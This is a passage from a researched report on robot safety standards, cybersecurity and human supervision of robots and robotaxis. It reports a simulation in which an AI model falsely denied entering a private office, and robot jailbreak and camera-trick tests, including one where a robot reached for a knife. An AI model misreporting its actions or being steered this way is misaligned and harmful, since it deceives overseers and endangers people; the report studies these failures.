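or once in about 4 million hours. The calculation depends on the channels failing independently. A power surge that destroys both at once would make it worthless, so engineers also have to guard against shared causes.

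This method works poorly for learned policies. Manufacturers know how often a relay fails, but nobody knows how often a neural network will fail in scenes unlike its training data. Running two copies of the network doesn't help, because both will misjudge the same images.

The usual solution is to put a simple safety controller around the policy. The policy chooses a movement, and the controller checks the robot's speed, position and force against fixed limits and stops the robot if it exceeds one. Engineers can certify the controller without knowing how the policy chooses movements. The policy can then fail at its task without being dangerous, as long as the controller can measure every dangerous thing the policy could do.

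### Keeping a distance or limiting the force

ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, and IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* notes that Europe has since adopted it. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new edition divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their protective functions, and specifies how to measure the greatest force a Class I robot can exert. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* adds that it includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

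The standard has one part for the robot itself and another for its use. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the second part now explicitly covers the tool on the end of the arm, the objects it handles and the safeguards around it. An arm that is safe on its own becomes dangerous when it holds a knife. The second part does not cover workplaces open to the public (ISO, 2025), so a robot that meets the standard in a factory does not automatically meet the requirements for a shop.

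One way to protect people without a fence is to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. Kim and colleagues give the formula for the minimum distance from ISO/TS 15066, which can be rearranged as

D = (u + w)T₁ + uT₂ + d + m

Here u is the person's speed and w the robot's. T₁ is how long the system takes to react, T₂ is how long the robot then takes to stop, and d is the distance the robot travels while braking. The margin m allows for errors in locating the robot and the person, and for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensors detect it.

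If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second, the minimum safe distance between them depends on how quickly the robot can stop. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a further 0.2 seconds to stop, 5 centimetres travelled while braking and a safety margin of 15 centimetres, that distance is 0.73 metres. If the robot's speed and stopping time both double, it grows to 1.25 metres. A fast robot in a crowded room would therefore be stopped much of the time.

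The alternative is to let the robot touch people but limit the force of contact. Neuromeka's motor station combined both ideas. A laser scanner monitored the surroundings, and a neural network identified which parts of the space were occupied. If someone came within 30 to 60 centimetres of the table, the robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed, and if they reached into the work area, it stopped. In a replay of data from ten motors, this added 9% to production time, whereas a simpler rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 20 centimetres of the table added 23%.

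At the reduced speed, the faster arm carried at most 0.295 joules of energy. That is below the published limits that Kim and colleagues used for a blow to the hand (0.49 joules) or the chest (1.6), but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11). Energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing the robot further, to 43% of its normal speed, would bring it within the limit for the face. The team did not think this was necessary because the arms worked 0.9 to 1.2 metres above the floor, but a worker who bent down to look at a cable could still put their face at that height.

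These figures also apply only to blunt impacts with a body part that is free to move. They don't cover a hand trapped against the table, or a burn from the soldering iron that one of the robot arms was holding. Kim and colleagues describe their safety monitor as a research prototype and did not seek certification for it. Certification would be difficult because the monitor uses a neural network to detect people.

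Google DeepMind also uses learned models to keep robots away from people. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company designs these models to stop work when someone enters the robot's operating area. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported in July 2026 that Gemini Robotics ER 2 waits until the area is empty before it resumes. Parada presented Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November as a further improvement in safety. This behaviour is useful, but it is not a certified stop. Even 1,000 test runs without an accident would be consistent with a true rate of three accidents per 1,000 runs.

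Learned models are more useful for dangers that a simple controller cannot measure. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a model watches a video of a small child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and estimates the last moment someone could step in. A force limit wouldn't help there, and it wouldn't stop a slow, gentle robot from leaving a pan of hot oil within the child's reach. A home robot needs both simple controls and learned models for protection, but only the simple controls have an established way to be certified.

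### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power is the standard last resort with a robot arm because its brakes lock and hold it in place, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. If a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 470 joules, roughly 300 times the limit for a blow to the chest. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even 1% of it would exceed the limit.

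A legged robot therefore has to stay balanced while it stops, or lower itself to the ground under control. Both require working motors, sensors and software, so the balance controller becomes part of the safety equipment. In many humanoids, that controller is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of software that performance levels are poorly suited to rating.

ISO is writing a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work, says it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO was still reviewing a committee draft. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that a project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January. A second part will cover how companies use such robots.

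The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover household robots. For those, ISO points to ISO 13482, a separate standard for service robots. Elon Musk has promised that Tesla will start selling its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, which is before the workplace standard is due.

China may move faster. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reported on 2 December that the industry ministry would consult the public for a week on plans for mandatory national standards, including ones for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids. These are proposals to write standards, so they don't bind manufacturers yet. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while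 fewer dealt with standards.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It creates a high-risk category for machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour, and an independent body must assess these machines before sale. Because the category depends on the safety function rather than the whole robot, a company that puts a conventional safety controller around a learned policy can probably avoid it. A learned monitor like Neuromeka's might fall within it, depending largely on whether a network that no longer changes after training counts as self-evolving. Either way, the law gives manufacturers another reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions.

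### 271 million miles without a driver

A self-driving car on a public road cannot rely on a simple safety layer that stops it whenever a person comes near. Such a car would be useless in a city, and stopping suddenly in traffic can cause a crash. Its developers therefore have to show that the driving itself is safe.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three (3 divided by the death rate), a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour. If some deaths occurred, or if the developer wanted to show a modest improvement, the distance could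 reach billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with remote staff available to help. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, though it proves their point about deaths only for a fleet with none, and Waymo's main comparison groups deaths with serious injuries. These are its results, with the numbers of crashes worked out from the percentages and differences it publishes:

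| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even though three crashes is a small number. A fleet that averaged eight serious crashes over this distance would have only about a 4% chance of having three or fewer, and eight would still be 86% below the human figure. If the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for about 13.6 million hours and had one serious crash every 4.5 million hours, compared with one every 230,000 hours for human drivers. This is the best evidence that machines can take over physical work where lives are at stake.

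The comparison counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The smallest reduction was in rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars had 88 of these with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 the company expected from human drivers. At junctions, they had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404.

Waymo produces these figures itself. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the total stood at 56.7 million miles, and anyone can check the crash counts against reports that companies must file with the US government. But some choices affect the result:

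- The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- The human figures leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. It made no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes human drivers look better than they are.
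- A crash counts as serious only if a police report confirms it. When Waymo can't get the report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so its count of three could rise.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did 4% worse than people, but the sample was small.

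The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted 22% of the 736 they examined, including 64 that involved Waymo's driverless cars. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's, the reduction would have been 36% instead of 68%. Their injury result depends less on such judgments, though they also excluded some cases in which a person complained of pain but left the scene.

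IIHS criticizes the data more than the cars. Companies have to report crashes but not how far they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. The evidence therefore supports the safety of Waymo's cars in certain cities, but not of driverless cars in general. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

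Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, years before it had this evidence. It uses a safety case to decide when a version of its software is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the remaining risk is reasonable. The crash record is then a check on that argument. Makers of household robots could do the same, and they would accumulate operating hours quickly once they had enough customers. Ten thousand robots working two hours a day would reach three million hours in 150 days.

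Comparing robots' safety with that of people doing the same work would be harder than comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. Police reports and traffic surveys give a fairly good crash rate for human drivers, but nobody keeps a similar count of injuries per hour of cooking or cleaning at home, and workplace injury records are incomplete. For outsiders to calculate a robot's accident rate, its maker would also have to publish its robots' working hours alongside their accidents, as Waymo does with its miles.

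## What do security requirements add?

Security requirements add protection against people who want a robot to fail. Safety tests estimate how often it fails by chance, so a low average failure rate is good evidence about accidents but much weaker evidence about attacks. Suppose a robot judges one scene a second and gets one in ten million dangerously wrong. In ordinary use, it makes a dangerous mistake about once every four months. But an attacker who works out what such a scene looks like can set it up on purpose, and the robot may then fail every time.

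Attackers can also make failures happen together. The two channels of an emergency stop hardly ever fail by chance on the same day, but someone who can disable one may be able to disable both. Robots that run the same software share its flaws, so an attack that works on one will probably work on thousands.

Such flaws have become easy to find. *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (2026) describes an AI tool that found 38 vulnerabilities in a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. This would previously have taken specialists months. Manufacturers can run similar tools before they sell a robot, but their defences often lag behind.

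### Flaws in Unitree's robots

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that an infected robot could also find and infect others nearby. The magazine knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

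The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. The company stopped replying in July, so they made the flaw public. On 29 September, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had already begun testing a Go2. Makris said the force had ignored his attempts to warn it.

In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed a different way to take over a G1 wirelessly. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree responded much better this time, fixing the part of the problem in its cloud service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. The remaining flaws are in the software on each robot, and The Hacker News could not confirm on 28 August that Unitree had released a fix for them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). In this case too, a compromised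 G1 could attack others, but Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far an attack would spread through a warehouse.

Laflamme warned that an attacker could turn off the collision detection of a G1, which weighs about 40 kilograms. A separate safety controller guards against this only if the robot's main computer can't change the controller's speed and force limits. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the main computer can change those limits too.

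### Remote control and camera images

Letting a company's staff take over a stuck robot remotely creates another security risk, because an intruder who gets into the connection may be able to control the robot too. Encryption and strict logins reduce this risk, but they don't stop a dishonest operator or prevent someone from jamming the signal.

A robot that loses contact can usually stop, and stopping is normally safe. In security work, though, an attacker may want the robot to stop. Fire doors often unlock when the power fails so that people can get out, while a bank vault stays locked to protect its contents. A patrol robot needs both kinds of protection. It must not run into anyone, and losing its signal must set off an alarm so that someone notices the gap.

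Manufacturers may also have a connection to a robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that Unitree's G1 contacted servers in China within seconds of starting, and that one of its programs both managed updates and received commands. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advises owners to keep Unitree's robots on isolated networks. Isolation protects the robots from many attacks but makes remote help and security updates harder to deliver.

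The G1 sent its maker a status report every five minutes. *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (2025) adds that its microphones recorded continuously without any indicator, and that it had software for streaming video to a cloud service. A G1 could therefore be used for spying, but the researchers could not confirm that any sound or pictures left the robot.

Some sites, such as military bases that ban camera phones, are unlikely to let a robot send images to an outside data centre. They can't use the policies that currently rank highest, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, unless the developers install them on site. Smaller models that run on the robot itself avoid the problem, and they are improving. Multiverse Computing shrank Physical Intelligence's π0.5 by 60%, so it fits on a small onboard computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical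 AI*, one small version scored 30.8% on a benchmark where the original scored 20.5%. Both scores are low, so a site that keeps its images private may have to accept a less capable robot.

### Misleading the policy

A learned policy acts on what it sees and hears, so an attacker may be able to manipulate a robot with a misleading instruction or object, without breaking into it. A *jailbreak* is an instruction that gets around a model's safety training. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI, describes an early test, BadRobot, with 277 malicious requests involving dangers such as injury and property damage.

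Google DeepMind released a newer test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, on 10 November 2026 to measure whether a robot's model resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The company also reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2, but it did not say the 99.5% was a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. It described Argon as a simulation engine that helped develop Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moves the robot's arms. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could mislead a working robot.

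Even 99.5% is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying. If each new wording has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of n wordings works is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

which is 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500. At 82% resistance, four attempts are enough for a better than even chance. A robot could lock out anyone who makes several suspicious requests, but an attacker with access to the same model could rehearse elsewhere and use only the wording that worked.

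Attackers often don't need to disguise a harmful request. In September 2026, the research group Robocurve gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and openly asked them to carry out five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly among the models and tasks, that model refused that task every time, and there were two refusals in the other 280 trials. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do the task, so these figures don't show how often the robots would have hurt someone.

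Robocurve also tested whether it could mislead robots through their cameras. SecurityLab's *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (2026) reports that even the most cautious of five systems was not fully protected against visual tricks. In the headline case, a blurred spot on the camera made a robot reach for a knife.

Tests that use only text can miss such failures. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when given a written description of the situation, but much worse when they controlled a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these are not the rates to expect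 in a real home. Nobody was attacking the models, and an attacker who exploited their confusion could probably cause worse failures.

### Guards, screeners and pharmacists

Keeping people or property secure is itself part of some jobs. Machines already do a good deal of this work, but people contribute more than movement:

| Work | What machines already do | What people add |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a building | Detect movement, record video and patrol set routes | Judging whether a stranger is a burglar or a lost visitor, and ordering people to leave |
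| Screening baggage | Scan checked bags and clear most of them automatically | Searching suspicious bags, questioning their owners and deciding what may fly |
| Handling medicines | Store, count and pack drugs, and record who takes them | Spotting a false prescription, and answering for mistakes under a professional licence |
| Handling cash | Count notes, detect forgeries and pay out money | Refilling machines, and explaining any money that is missing |
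| Protecting nuclear and military sites | Detect intruders and inspect dangerous areas | Deciding who may enter and whether to use force |

Much of a guard's work can be done remotely. Private guards in many countries have few powers beyond those of any other citizen, and mostly ask people to leave or call the police. Someone in a control room could call the police too, and could ask people to leave through a robot's loudspeaker. Physically stopping an intruder is harder, because a robot strong enough to hold a struggling adult would be hard to keep within the force limits that protect everyone else.

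A guard also has to report honestly what happened. In another of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. An employer would be wiser to rely on the robot's location records than on its description of a patrol.

Legal responsibility is harder to hand over to a machine. In the United States, a pharmacist shares responsibility with the prescriber for making sure that a prescription for a controlled drug has a legitimate medical purpose. A dispensing robot can count the tablets, but it holds no licence that a regulator could revoke. In 2017, a nurse in Tennessee overrode the safeguards on a hospital drug cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died, and a jury later convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide. If a robot had made the choice,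 the hospital or the manufacturer would presumably have been held responsible. Legislators could write rules assigning that responsibility without any advance in robotics, so this obstacle is separate from robots' limited dexterity.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, points out that testing a model does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. For example, a robot might pass every jailbreak test and still not be allowed to open a certain door.

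Under an 18-month contract reported in early December 2026, the security company Asylon will test Agility's Digit humanoid on aircraft inspections at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. It is Agility's first defence project, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The trial may show whether Digit can get around an aircraft and examine it reliably. A robot can supply evidence about whether an aircraft is fit to fly without having the authority to declare it so.

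### What the rules require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, but only for attacks that could affect safety. It does not cover a camera that leaks pictures of a factory without endangering anyone. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January, also mainly addresses physical danger. A machine's control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the machine must record interventions in its safety software.

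The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is broader, covering most products that connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product. From 11 December 2027, they may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must normally provide security updates for at least five years. The reporting duty would not have required Unitree to notify the authorities of the 2025 flaw merely because researchers had found it, but the 2027 rules would require the company to have a process for handling researchers' reports. Products made solely for defence or national security are exempt.

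The United States has focused on where robots are made. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-made humanoids, robot dogs and other autonomous mobile robots for sale. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* lists hacking and supply-chain risks among the reasons. *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots* (Ford, 2026) reports that the rule covers mobile robots over two kilograms that navigate by themselves, possibly including advanced vacuum cleaners, but not stationary industrial robots.

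American companies can fall under the rule too. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* explains that domestic components must make up 65% of total component cost, rising to 75% in 2029. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption based on an individual risk assessment.

The FCC still allows sales of models it had already approved, and people can keep the robots they own. A robot with a known flaw can therefore stay on the market, while a more secure new one from abroad needs an exemption. The rule may reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but it does little to make existing robots secure. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) reports that China called the rule protectionist, and puts China's share of the humanoid market at about 85%.

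The rule also does not cover federal purchases. A bill described by the Office of Senator Tom Cotton would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, from "foreign entities of concern". The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill with similar limits for the military, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post.

### People can be bribed and deceived too

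Security provided by people is often poor. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. In 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached a building full of highly enriched uranium. Sensors detected them, but an important camera had been broken for months, and guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work.

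People can be fooled too, so the better argument for keeping them in these jobs is that they fail in different ways from machines. A bribed guard might open one gate for one shift, and the next guard may refuse the money or report the offer. A flaw in shared software could open every gate at once. However, robots don't take bribes or get bored, and a single update can fix a flaw in all of them, while a company has to retrain its guards one by one.

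Using a robot and a guard together can be much stronger than using either alone, because an attacker has to get past two different defences. If a robot misses one intruder in ten and a guard independently misses one in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. But a guard who relies on the robot's alarms is not independent of it. The guards at Y-12 had grown used to frequent false alarms. If a patrol robot raises 200 false alarms for every real one, a guard who ignores every alarm will be right 99.5% of the time but will miss every intruder.

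## How do people supervise robots at work?

Some people who supervise robots control every movement, and others visit a robot only after it has broken down. The more a robot does by itself, the more robots one person can look after, but the less that person knows about the situation when something goes wrong. Supervision doesn't always make a robot safer. In January 2026, a driverless taxi in Texas stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

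### From the joystick to the repair van

| Design | Who acts | If the link fails | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The person makes every movement | The robot has to stop, even halfway through a task | Less than about 0.3 seconds for driving |
| Shared control | The person and the robot each control part of the same task | The robot can keep its grip or balance, but the work stops | A fraction of a second |
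| Approval | The robot proposes an action, and moves only if the person agrees | The robot waits | Seconds or minutes, if it is waiting somewhere safe |
| Remote assistance | The robot works alone and sends a question when it is unsure | The robot carries on if it can, or stops somewhere safe | Seconds, or longer if it isn't in anyone's way |
| On-site staff | Someone goes to the robot and clears the fault | The repair can go ahead, but staff may not know that the robot has stopped | Minutes to hours |

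The 0.3-second limit on delay comes from remote-driving research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey produced from a US Senate inquiry. A car at 30 miles an hour travels four metres in that time. The truck developer Aurora (2026) and six other self-driving companies described their methods in letters to Markey. Of the seven, Tesla gives its remote staff the most control. As a last resort, they may drive a stuck robotaxi, but can take over only at 2 miles an hour or less and can't go faster than 10. At 10 miles an hour, the car travels 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

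Shared control is common in research on surgical robots. For example, software can keep the instruments centered in the camera view while the surgeon moves them. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (May 2026) tested a different division of the work, in which a robot managed the trailing thread while a surgeon sewed.

When a Motional robotaxi meets an unusual obstruction, it stops and sends a proposed plan to remote staff for approval. They can accept the plan or replace it, for instance with two lane changes. The car checks that the way is clear before it moves. If remote help doesn't solve the problem, Motional may send a field crew.

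Aurora's staff can only give advice. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Markey's office sees serious risks in the companies' delays, which average from 0.1 to at least 0.3 seconds and reach 0.5 seconds in the worst case, at May Mobility. This criticism is weaker for remote assistance than for remote driving, because a worker needs several seconds to understand the scene anyway and the car is supposed to check a suggested path against its own sensors. The office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

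### How many robots can one person look after?

Suppose one person looks after N robots. Each robot needs λ (lambda) interventions an hour, and each intervention lasts τ (tau) hours. The share of the person's time that this takes, called the load, is

load = Nλτ

If each robot needs help twice an hour for three minutes, λ is 2 and τ is 0.05, so each robot takes up a tenth of the person's time and ten robots take up all of it. One person could keep up with ten robots only if the requests arrived at perfectly even intervals. In practice, some requests will coincide, and at other times the person will have nothing to do.

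If the requests arrive at random and each takes exactly three minutes, the average wait before the person can start on one is

wait = load × τ / (2 × (1 − load))

| Robots | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 7 | 70% | 3.5 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Grows without limit |

About seven robots is therefore a sensible number for one person. The formula overstates the wait, especially at high loads, because a robot that is already stuck sends no new requests. If two people look after 14 robots together, the average wait falls from 3.5 minutes to about 1.5, because one can answer while the other is busy.

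The formula assumes that robots get stuck independently of one another. If a warehouse's wireless network fails and seven robots each need a three-minute restart, one person needs 21 minutes to restart them all, and the last robot waits 18 minutes. If this happened once a month, it would add only seven interventions to the roughly 10,000 the robots already need, so a manager who planned staffing from the average load would not see the problem. Sharing the work doesn't help much, because everyone's robots stop at once.

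### Seventy people for 3,000 taxis

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. About half were in the United States and half in the Philippines. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help the cars, but Waymo's staffing figures give an upper limit. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was giving over 400,000 rides a week, so its staff could spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each. Its cars also drove more than 4 million miles a week. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is more than 200,000 hours, so staff could have been helping for no more than about 6% of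 the driving time. The true share must be lower, because staff also spend time waiting for requests and dealing with the police after collisions.

This is good evidence that people in the Philippines are not secretly driving the cars. But it doesn't show how many rides would have failed without help, since ten seconds of advice may rescue a ride that would otherwise have ended in a blocked lane. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Fortune that Waymo's service "is not autonomous driving" because it has so many people behind the scenes (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). He called it highly automated instead, which fits these numbers well.

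Self-driving cars seem to need less help from people than they used to, although the companies publish little evidence of this. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile than before and resolve most of them before a person answers. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. This shows that the cars improved more at passing obstacles than at handling other problems, but not that they needed less help overall.

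Remote workers are a small part of the staff. Waymo's letter also lists mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who prepare the cars for passengers. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a depot worker said the job included removing human faeces from the back seats. People in these jobs have to be near the cars, so a company cannot spread them across the country as it can remote workers.

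Waymo's fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by 30 November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If the company still had 70 remote workers on duty, each would cover about 64 cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars sent so many confirmation requests that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

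During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, according to Waymo data reported in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and emergency workers moved two more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

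Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. They worked in smaller power cuts, when few cars sent requests at the same time. If 1,000 cars send requests at once and each takes 30 seconds to answer, all 70 workers would need about seven minutes to answer them, even if they did nothing else. By then, some cars would have reached another dark traffic light.

Stopped cars can also trap one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noted for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a certain order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks. Adding workers doesn't help if they can't connect to the cars.

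Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo began sending cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with less help when the traffic lights were out, and improved its staffing for large incidents. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone can move the car.

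Another solution is to run fewer cars when staff are overloaded. Zoox does this, and Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and Waymo suspended the service. Running fewer cars limits the damage, but it also leaves fewer available when people may most need a ride.

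### Homes, shops and a damaged reactor

The company 1X makes NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would not be fully autonomous at first and that remote operators would control it. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра described an operator steering it with a virtual-reality headset.

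An operator who controls a robot's every movement can serve only one robot at a time. If each home needs an hour of work a day, one person could serve eight homes in an eight-hour shift, provided the owners accept appointments that don't overlap. Owners must also let the operator see inside their homes. 1X expects its software to take over more of the work as the company collects data, and using remote operators lets it sell the robot before that happens.

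Videos are a poor guide to how much robots do without human control. 钟's *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that some of NEO's movements in a July demonstration were pre-programmed or remotely controlled. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October and found that only three, all from Figure, clearly described the robot as autonomous.

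Robots in shops need less help, so one person can cover many of them. In 2025, the news site Rest of World described workers in Manila who each monitored about 50 robots restocking drinks in Japanese convenience stores. When a robot dropped a can, the worker used a headset and joysticks to pick it up. The robots made mistakes about 4% of the time. This probably means that they mishandled 4% of items, because if they had needed help for 4% of their running time, 50 robots would have kept two people fully busy.

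Delivery robots can tolerate a longer delay if the operator chooses where to go and the robot controls its own wheels. In 2019, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia guided Kiwibot's delivery robots around Berkeley by sending them a new point to aim for every five to ten seconds. A half-second delay matters little with this method, as long as the robot can stop for a pedestrian on its own.

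In nuclear clean-up, people use teleoperation, even though it is slow, because radiation keeps them away. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, operators used a long telescopic device to remove the first sample of melted fuel in November 2024. The sample weighed about 0.7 grams, out of an estimated 880 tonnes. The first attempt, in August, stopped before it properly began because workers on site had assembled the device's pipes in the wrong order. Nuclear sites can justify one or more operators per robot because the alternative is to expose people to radiation or leave the work undone.

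### Surgeons and pig gallbladders

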